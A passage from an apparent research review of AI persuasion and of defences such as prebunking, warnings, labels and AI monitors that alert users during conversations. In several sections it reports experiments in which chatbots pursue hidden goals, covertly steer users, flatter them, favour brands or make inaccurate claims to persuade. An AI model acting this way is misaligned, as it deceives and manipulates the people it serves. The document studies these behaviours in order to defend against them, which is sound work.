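Developers can also train a model to persuade. In the more successful of two methods tested in the 2025 experiments, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This resembles Christiano's attacker, who sends the strongest of several drafts. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and it made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less.

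Ordinary product updates could matter more than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a gain of 3.2 points from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. The update also lowered the model's share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

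This trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy appeared repeatedly. Across all the conversations, an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals judged 81 percent of claims accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 percent under most instructions to 62 percent when the instructions called for facts and evidence. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personalization would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate.

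The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. In the 2026 contests, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

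### What a filter would have to catch

A filter that looks for tricks or emotional language would miss much of this persuasion. In the 2026 contests, the AI used fewer emphatic and exaggerating words than the humans, so a filter for such words would have flagged the human debaters first. The AI's messages resemble a good briefing. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan observe in *Can AI persuade us?* that people tend to take fluency, coherence and detail as signs of expertise, even when the information is flawed.

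Fact-checking would catch more, though perhaps not enough. Suppose 30 percent of the 37 claims in a conversation are false and an advisor silently deletes them, leaving 26. In the experiment, cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the loss follows a logarithmic curve, cutting them to 26 would reduce the effect by about 1.3 points out of roughly 14, and the true claims would account for the rest. This rough estimate ignores that people who learn of several falsehoods might stop trusting the persuader altogether. That possibility is a good reason for an advisor to announce false claims instead of deleting them. The advisor would also have to work fast, because 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds.

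It isn't clear that an advisor should interfere with a persuader's true claims. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 20 accurate and relevant facts may simply have learned something, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed. The danger is in the facts the persuader leaves out. An advisor can find those only by doing its own research on the issue, and if it then supplies them, it has to choose which ones to include and so becomes a persuader too.

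The experiment with the slowed AI suggests a cruder defense, in which an advisor condenses every long message from a stranger to about 50 words without having to judge its content. If condensed messages work like short ones, the most persuasive AIs would have only about as much influence as a coached debater. Honest messages would lose as much detail as manipulative ones.

### Votes and political action

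AI shifts people's choices between well-known candidates less than their opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that three rounds of messages moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. People who initially opposed the AI's candidate moved more than existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters after about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI. The shifts reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, where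 voters presumably had weaker opinions.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The use of factual information was among the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less effective. Across countries and models, AIs that argued for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stay factual. An accurate fact-checker would therefore have issued more warnings about claims made for right-leaning candidates, and those candidates' supporters might well have concluded that it was biased.

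The methods that best change people's opinions may not be the best for getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and small requests before larger ones, was the most effective, at 23.7 points. The conversations mainly mobilized people who already sympathized with the cause. An AI advisor that flags pressure and emotional appeals would find more of them in these conversations than in a policy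 debate, but blocking everything except plain information would still leave most of the effect.

### Personalization

Personal data might make AI even more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4, which in some debates received personal information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that people would come to agree more with its side were 81.7 percent higher than with a human debater. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to nearly 65 percent. Without the information, the increase was 21.3 percent and could have been due to chance. The experiment was fairly small, and the margin of error for the 81.7 percent figure runs from 26 to 161 percent.

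Other tests found much less benefit from tailoring messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored messages using up to nine personal attributes. On average, these messages persuaded people no better than a well-written generic one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. Hackenburg and colleagues did detect a gain in 2025 with a far larger sample, but tailoring added only 0.4 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5.

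The persuaders in the 2025 experiments knew little more about people than their demographics, politics and a short explanation of their views. Using these details to personalize messages made them only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that most people respond to a given message in similar ways. It doesn't show that the years of conversations a personal AI advisor would hold would be useless to a persuader. But keeping those conversations private might protect a citizen less than expected, because an attacker who can't see them may lose little by sending whatever works on everyone else.

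### How long the effects last

After a month, a third or somewhat more of the persuasive effect usually remains. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and Lin and colleagues found about a third. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 contests again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. They could detect no effect on donations after about four and a half months. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

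A campaign needs its effect to last only until people vote. A conversation with a persuasive AI in the spring would have lost most of its influence by a November election, but one in the final week might keep much of it. Citizens would therefore need their advisors most just before the vote, when they have the least time to check what they are told. Repeated conversations might also sustain or strengthen the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

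### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, whereas a campaign has to attract people's attention. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. One advertisement, which offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages.

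In survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising, though advertising would be much easier to expand. This comparison favors chatbots because the researchers assumed that an advertisement has only 1 percent as much effect in real life as in a survey, but made no such reduction for chatbots. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

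A field experiment from the summer of 2026 gives stronger grounds for doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a general-purpose AI assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

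The hidden persuader had few opportunities to raise its topic. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic related to jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention it. The share rose to 60 percent after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But limited exposure can't fully explain the small effect. Even if the entire effect came from that 60 percent, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, which suggests that passing remarks persuade much less than a discussion.

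Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections also struggled to start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number that used AI to text with voters, in some cases to change their minds. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, one company messaged more than a million voters for a Democratic-aligned group and had more than 10,000 conversations, about one for every 100 people. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) cites similar figures from another vendor, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages. That vendor estimates that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, so at most about 2 percent of recipients have a conversation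 that long.

These figures come from companies that sell the service, and they measure replies rather than changed votes. The chatbots tested by Chen and colleagues still had an effect of about 5 percentage points on support for an immigration policy a month later. If the Wisconsin conversations had been as effective at winning votes, 10,000 of them would have gained the candidate about 500 votes. That gain could not explain the candidate's large margin of victory. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports a similarly modest effect for political texts in general.

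Campaigns may find better ways to reach people. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expects AI agents to persuade voters by phone. A call is harder to ignore than a text, but it might take away the AI's main advantage, because speaking the 294 words it could write in under a second takes about two minutes.

Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns are full of conflicting messages, and that voters can avoid or ignore the ones they dislike. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments heard one side at a time and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and AI may do little better once opponents answer it, although even 500 votes can decide a close race.

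## What people can resist without AI: prebunking, media literacy and labels

A personal AI advisor is worth its drawbacks and risks only if it protects people better than simpler methods do. Psychologists have tested ways to strengthen people's resistance to persuasion since the early 1960s, and some of these methods have reached millions of people as short videos. They don't need an AI to read anyone's mail, and most let people judge each message themselves.

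### Inoculation against persuasion

Inoculation theory is the idea that people resist persuasion better after meeting a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. McGuire (1961) reasoned in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs. They stay confident of beliefs they have never had to defend, and a strong attack can easily shake those beliefs. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment.

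An inoculation begins with a threat, a sign that a person's belief is open to attack, which gives them a reason to prepare. The person then reads a few weak arguments against the belief, with a refutation of each.

In McGuire's experiment, 168 students at the University of Illinois read passages about four health beliefs that nearly all students accepted, for example that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. They thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. Before reading a strong attack on a belief, some read arguments for it, some read two objections to it with refutations, and some read both. The attack used either the objections they had seen refuted or new ones. The table shows how strongly they held the belief afterward on a 15-point scale. Without any attack or defense, the average was 12.44.

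| Reading before the attack | After an attack with the refuted objections | After an attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation gave almost complete protection against the objections it covered and practically none against new ones. Other experiments that McGuire cites found some protection against new objections, though less than against the refuted ones. Supporting arguments clearly helped only when combined with refutation, perhaps because students took them seriously once they had seen that the belief could be challenged. The weakness against new objections matters a lot when the persuader is an AI that makes 37 checkable claims in a conversation and can choose different ones for each person, because nobody can refute all of those claims in advance.

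The basic effect has held up. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis's first inoculation experiment on 679 students at Dutch universities. The attack, which came two to seven days after the treatment, lowered belief by 2.2 points among students who had read nothing beforehand, 2.4 among those who had read supporting arguments and 1.4 among those who had been inoculated. But on one of the two topics, the benefits of antibiotics, inoculated students did not clearly do better than untreated ones.

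This procedure does not require the belief to be true. A party could inoculate its supporters against accurate criticism of its leader by showing them weak versions of the criticism and refuting those versions. Whether inoculation in McGuire's sense is good for a democracy therefore depends on what it helps people resist.

### Prebunking with games and videos

Prebunking teaches people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. It applies McGuire's procedure to these techniques instead of to particular beliefs, because false stories change constantly but rely on much the same techniques. In the online game *Bad News*, players create and spread mild, humorous misinformation on a simulated social network.

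*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five animated videos, each about 90 seconds long, that the researchers made with Google's Jigsaw unit. Each video covers one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. It warns viewers about misinformation, explains how the technique works and shows it in a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

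In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one and then rated invented social media posts. The prebunking videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The gains were smaller for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.44) and for deciding what to share (0.10 to 0.34).

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers were shown a single headline and asked to pick the technique it used from four options. They chose correctly about 5 percentage points more often than similar users who had not seen a video. This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them, but it is a respectable result for an advertisement people could skip. The advertisements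 cost 5 cents per view, or roughly $1 for each additional person who could identify the technique the next day.

Every test headline in the YouTube experiment contained a manipulation technique, so the experiment couldn't show whether the videos had also made people suspicious of honest headlines.

These lessons are also a poor match for AI that persuades mostly by supplying many facts. A viewer who has learned to spot outrage and false dichotomies might find little to object to in its messages. Prebunking seems better suited to AI that asks people to sign petitions, where emotional appeals worked better than facts.

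### Telling better discernment from greater distrust

People can catch more false stories simply by calling more stories false. Discernment is the ability to tell true from false content, as distinct from distrusting everything more. Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, offers a way to measure the two separately. A common measure of discernment is:

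d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of false headlines a person calls false, and F is the share of true headlines the person calls false. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose someone calls 70 percent of false headlines false, but also calls 30 percent of true ones false. Their d′ is about 1.0. After a training course, they call 80 percent of false headlines false and 42 percent of true ones. Their d′ is still about 1.0, so the course has made them more distrustful but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. If the second figure had stayed at 30 percent, d′ would have risen to about 1.4. Because most news is true, the added distrust produces more errors than it prevents. If 90 of every 100 headlines are true, this person rejects one more false headline than before and about 11 more true ones.

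Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, recounts a dispute over whether prebunking improves discernment. A 2023 reanalysis of earlier experiments concluded that prebunking games had made players more skeptical of all news without improving their discernment. Proponents of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more skeptical or more credulous overall.

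Stafford finds this fairly convincing but points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as using examples of misinformation that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, also reached a favorable result. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20, but it did not clearly make people less willing to share misinformation. This analysis presumably includes some of the same experiments, so it is only partly independent evidence.

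Prebunking did less well when a headline's truth was independent of its style. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The studies used true and false claims from real news and varied whether the headline was emotionally manipulative. A prebunking video helped people notice the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

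The video did help when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws people's attention to whether content is accurate. The combination improved discernment by increasing belief in true headlines. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments on such prompts, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people chose to share.

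These findings can be reconciled. If a test uses manipulative posts as its bad examples and neutral posts as its good ones, anyone who has learned to spot the technique will pass. That skill doesn't always separate true from false in real news, because some accurate stories are written to provoke outrage and some false ones are dull. A person who judged by emotional language would distrust the emotional but accurate film about the released prisoner and trust the calm but false text about the polling station.

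Prebunking may also help with only some kinds of falsehood. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a treatment focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action. It did not help them judge true statements favoring delay, or true or false statements favoring action.

### How quickly the protection fades

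Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. Some participants received a booster, a second and often shorter treatment, after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The effects are best compared within each row because the outcomes differ between formats.

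| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The evidence on how long the videos' effects last is mixed. The experiment in the table still found most of the effect after 29 days without a booster, yet Maertens and colleagues also write that video effects lost statistical significance within two weeks. The game's effects have lasted longer in other research. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which the game's benefits wore off after two months, but lasted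 three months when researchers tested the players repeatedly during that time.

Repeated tests may work because they refresh people's memory. In experiments by Maertens and colleagues, people's memory of the lesson predicted its effect better than their motivation to resist misinformation did. The most effective booster video explained the technique again without the warning about danger. A video that stressed the danger without repeating the lesson added little.

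The timing suits elections reasonably well. An election authority could show a video a month before the vote and a reminder two weeks later. It would have to repeat this for every election and choose examples that no party regarded as aimed at its supporters. Roozenbeek and colleagues used only nonpolitical, fictitious examples for a similar reason.

### Media literacy and the cost in trust

Besides manipulation techniques, media literacy teaching can cover how to check a source, compare accounts of an event or recognize partisan slant. It ranges from school courses to lists of tips on social media. The evidence for the short versions is modest. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a trial in which brief tips improved people's detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations, a smaller effect than their own videos had on recognition of manipulation techniques.

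A larger concern is that methods for countering misinformation can also lower belief in true claims. A 2024 experiment with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. It did not test inoculation, although Stafford cites it as independent evidence against it. In the United States and Poland, most versions of the tested methods lowered belief in false claims, but many also lowered belief in true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

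Among the Americans, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by about 0.36 points on the study's rating scale, compared with 0.14 for tips on spotting misinformation. The researchers also wrote tips on spotting partisan bias, which they hoped would make people careful without making them cynical. These tips did not clearly lower belief in false claims, and they slightly lowered belief in true ones. Only the fact-checks improved discernment. A week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the harmful ones.

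For most people, disbelieving more false news is not worth even a small loss of belief in true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It found that people were already good at telling true news from false, and that they doubted true stories more often than they believed false ones. A lesson that makes such people warier adds to the error they already make more often.

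Some educators want to extend media literacy to chatbots. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes that students experience a chatbot's failures for themselves, for example by catching it flattering them or inventing a citation. On this view, telling students that chatbots make mistakes is like giving them McGuire's supporting arguments, which offered little protection unless people also saw an attack refuted. Komissarov bases the proposal on classroom observations and says it still needs a rigorous test.

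### Labels for falsehood and for origin

A label can help people who have had no training, because it appears with the message. Fact-check labels concern whether a claim is true, while "AI-generated" labels and provenance marks concern where the material came from.

A voter who receives the false text about the polling station needs a fact-check label on it, and the label has to arrive in time. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that fact-checks are unlikely to reach everyone who saw the original claim, that some readers don't believe them, and that a falsehood can keep influencing people even after they accept the correction.

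An "AI-generated" label could expose a fabricated recording of a candidate, but it doesn't show whether content is accurate. An election office might use AI to draft a correct notice, and someone could write a false one by hand. Readers who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would reject the correct notice. If they also came to expect labels on everything made with AI, an unlabeled fake might fool them more easily.

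A provenance mark is a record attached to a file, often with a digital signature, that shows who made the file and how it has been edited. It is most useful for proving that a file is authentic. For example, a newspaper can sign a photograph so that readers can check that nobody has altered it. A missing mark proves little, because many authentic files never had one and a screenshot can remove it.

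The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies mainly on disclosures of origin. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Under the Act as adopted, these duties would apply from August 2, 2026. A campaign could meet the first duty by having its chatbot identify itself as AI in its opening message, but the voter would still not know which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for or which facts it was leaving out.

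Disclosing the commercial purpose may not be enough either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

### A short warning about persuasive chatbots

A one-paragraph warning has produced one of the largest protective effects against AI persuasion so far. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans across two experiments discussed political topics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some first read a warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasize one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in people's beliefs by 48 percent.

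Orchinik and Rand drew on persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. It holds that people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they work. When people recognize an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge to interpret the message, and what seemed like information may start to look like a tactic. A shopper who learns that a salesperson earns a commission hears the same praise for a sofa differently. People may not suspect a chatbot they normally use to look things up unless something prompts them to.

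Wood and Quinn (2003) note in *Forewarned and forearmed* that experimenters who study attitude change usually don't warn participants that an appeal is coming, partly because they want it to have its full effect. Experiments without a warning may therefore overstate how much a persuader could sway an alert public.

In the first of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a choice of which of two housing charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.9. In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5, and the warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points. The confidence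 interval ran from no reduction to 6.5 points, so this experiment would not be convincing alone.

A third group in the second experiment read the same warning and also learned which side the AI had been instructed to argue. They shifted 3.5 points less than people who saw no warning, a reduction not detectably larger than the one from the general warning alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the extra detail, but the result suggests that a general reminder that chatbots can have motives may provide much of the benefit of a more specific disclosure.

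The 48 percent figure pools the two experiments, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent. It depends somewhat on the method, because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and type of warning before averaging. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, while beliefs in the unwarned groups had shifted by 8.4 points on average. That looks more like a reduction of a quarter than a half, though averaging percentages and averaging points weight the topics differently, so the results need not match.

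The design could also make the warning look less effective than it was. The AI nearly always argued against the person's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they hear in between. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not have been persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part.

Either way, the warning is a demanding standard for a personal AI advisor. Suppose an advisor's warning removes a message's whole effect if the user heeds it and none of the effect otherwise. Even if the advisor recognized every manipulative message, its user would have to heed almost half the warnings to match the 48 percent. An advisor could show its user the same paragraph, but a website or a poster could do that too.

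It is unclear whether the warning would keep working, because Orchinik and Rand measured beliefs right after the conversation, and people had read the warning just before it. Someone who sees the same notice above every chat for a year may stop reading it. In a different setting, the AI Watchdog trial, briefing people on manipulative tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed a chatbot's steering, though the trial had only 150 participants. Orchinik and Rand add that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, than for political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides.

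They also measured people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. That could easily have been chance, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 2.4 points. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people can tell when the warning applies. Every AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the warning was always justified. People who read it might have discounted an honest chatbot's accurate answers just as heavily while still reporting the same trust in AI overall. Testing this would require giving the same warning to people who then talk with a chatbot that has no side to argue, and measuring whether they learn less from it.

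## AI monitors that warn people during a conversation

Orchinik and Rand showed every reader the same paragraph before the chatbot had written anything. A monitor, by contrast, is a second AI that reads a person's conversation with another AI and warns the person of suspected manipulation. It can point to the misleading message and stay silent when the other AI is honest. In 2026, three research groups tested warnings during live conversations between people and manipulative chatbots.

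### How a monitor works

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, built a monitor from an ordinary commercial language model and about a page of instructions. Each round of the conversation has three steps:

1. The other AI sends the person a message.
2. The monitor reads the transcript so far, without the other AI's private reasoning, and either stays silent or sends the person a private note.
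3. The person replies and can follow the note or ignore it.

After the last round, the person makes a decision. The monitor can't block or rewrite messages, and it never communicates with the other AI.

The monitor is instructed to step in only when it sees clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt, impersonated authority, suspicious claims, or pressure that increases after the person resists. It should stay silent if a request looks routine, its concern is speculative, or it has nothing new to add. Each note gives a risk level and a two- or three-sentence warning that includes one concrete thing the person can do.

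In one conversation, an AI broker kept recommending a fund called Harbor to someone who had calculated that another fund, Anchor, had the higher expected return. In a note, the monitor explained that the broker was playing down expected value and exaggerating Harbor's benefits, and advised the person to stick to the calculation.

### A trial with hidden goals

Wachowiak and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 people recruited online. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, whether to pitch a bold or a safe business plan, and which of three funds to invest in. The AI was honest in two of the tasks, chosen at random, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling the fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants had a monitor for all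 four tasks and the rest had none.

The manipulative AI steered people to its target decision 65.4 percent of the time without a monitor and 30.4 percent of the time with one, even though the monitor was an older and weaker model than the manipulative AI. The monitor reduced the success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the business pitch. In the hiring task the reduction was only 19 points, which could have been chance.

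Hiring is the task most like politics because it involves weighing one candidate's strengths against another's, and anyone who helps with that will raise doubts about both. By contrast, finding the fund with the best expected return takes only arithmetic, and a simple website clearly doesn't need access to all of someone's personal files. In the hiring task, the monitor too often mistook an honest assistant's discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for manipulation. It would probably have the same trouble with a conversation about two candidates for mayor.

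The monitor also led people working with an honest AI to make the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, it flagged honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation and reinforced some people's existing wish to avoid the worst outcome. The harm was less clear in the file access task, where people usually offered the assistant a few specific files instead of the whole folder. In the business pitch, people with a monitor made better decisions. Whether the overall harm is acceptable depends on how many of a person's conversations are with manipulative AI.

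These figures are imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 120 conversations with a manipulative AI and 120 with an honest one. By a rough calculation, the 35-point reduction in manipulation has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 8.6-point adverse effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large.

### Weak monitors and strong persuaders

A citizen's monitor may be weaker than the persuader it faces, so Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models played both the persuader and the person being persuaded. In one of the 14 scenarios, a colleague has selfish reasons for promoting a candidate in a group vote. In each of seven model families, the most capable model tried to persuade the least capable one.

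| Monitor | Hidden goals achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the target | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the persuader | 10.8% |

A weak monitor reduced manipulation by 21.2 points, and one as capable as the persuader reduced it by only another 2.7. This looks better for the defender than the parity argument suggests. One likely reason is that these monitors had an easier job than Christiano's ideal defender. They could look for guilt, urgency and repeated pressure, which even a weak model can recognize, instead of predicting how a message would change someone's mind. The gap between weak and strong monitors might be larger against a persuader that avoided those tactics.

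The simulation probably overstates the protection too. The simulated people followed the monitor's advice much more closely than real people did, and no single model predicted human decisions well. The monitors also did more damage to honest assistants, whose success fell by 14.8 points. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulation to compare designs and don't treat it as an estimate of human susceptibility.

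In some runs, the simulated person had no monitor, only an instruction to watch for urgency, flattery, guilt and unverifiable claims. The instruction worked nearly as well as some monitors, which raises the question of whether a monitor is necessary, though several other monitors did better. Explanations also seemed to matter. Persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points more often when a monitor could send only a fixed notice of risk than when it could explain what was wrong. Nobody has yet repeated either comparison with people, who might skip the explanations or forget the instruction during a conversation.

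### Resisting without noticing

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that appears as an animated dog beside the chat window. The dog watches the conversation and barks when its classifier, a separate language model, detects one of five behaviors: flattering the person, favoring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics nobody asked about, and making harmful suggestions. Each bark comes with the name of the suspected behavior and a question about the exchange, which prompts the person to reconsider without telling them what to choose.

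In the trial, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The chatbot tried each of the five behaviors once per task. After each attempt, the person had to make a choice, such as whether to accept a suggestion. People could also flag any message they found manipulative. The researchers compared immediate warnings with briefings beforehand, and tested each with and without a writing task.

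| Protection | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning with a required written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the immediate warning that people could simply dismiss produced a statistically significant drop in compliance. In one choice between two hotels, the chatbot described the more expensive, lower-rated one more warmly. Half the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who received dismissable warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected that requiring a written reply would strengthen the warning. The requirement appeared to weaken it, but with 30 people per group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily have been chance.

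The warnings changed what people did without making them more likely to notice manipulation. Across the whole trial, 80 percent of participants flagged no messages. The group that best resisted manipulation flagged only slightly more messages than the unprotected group, and its members reported no greater awareness of it afterward.

Part of this may come from how the researchers measured noticing. Flagging a message took an extra click that didn't help with the person's trip, and someone whose dog had just barked had little reason to report the same message again. But the awareness ratings don't have this problem, and they showed no effect either.

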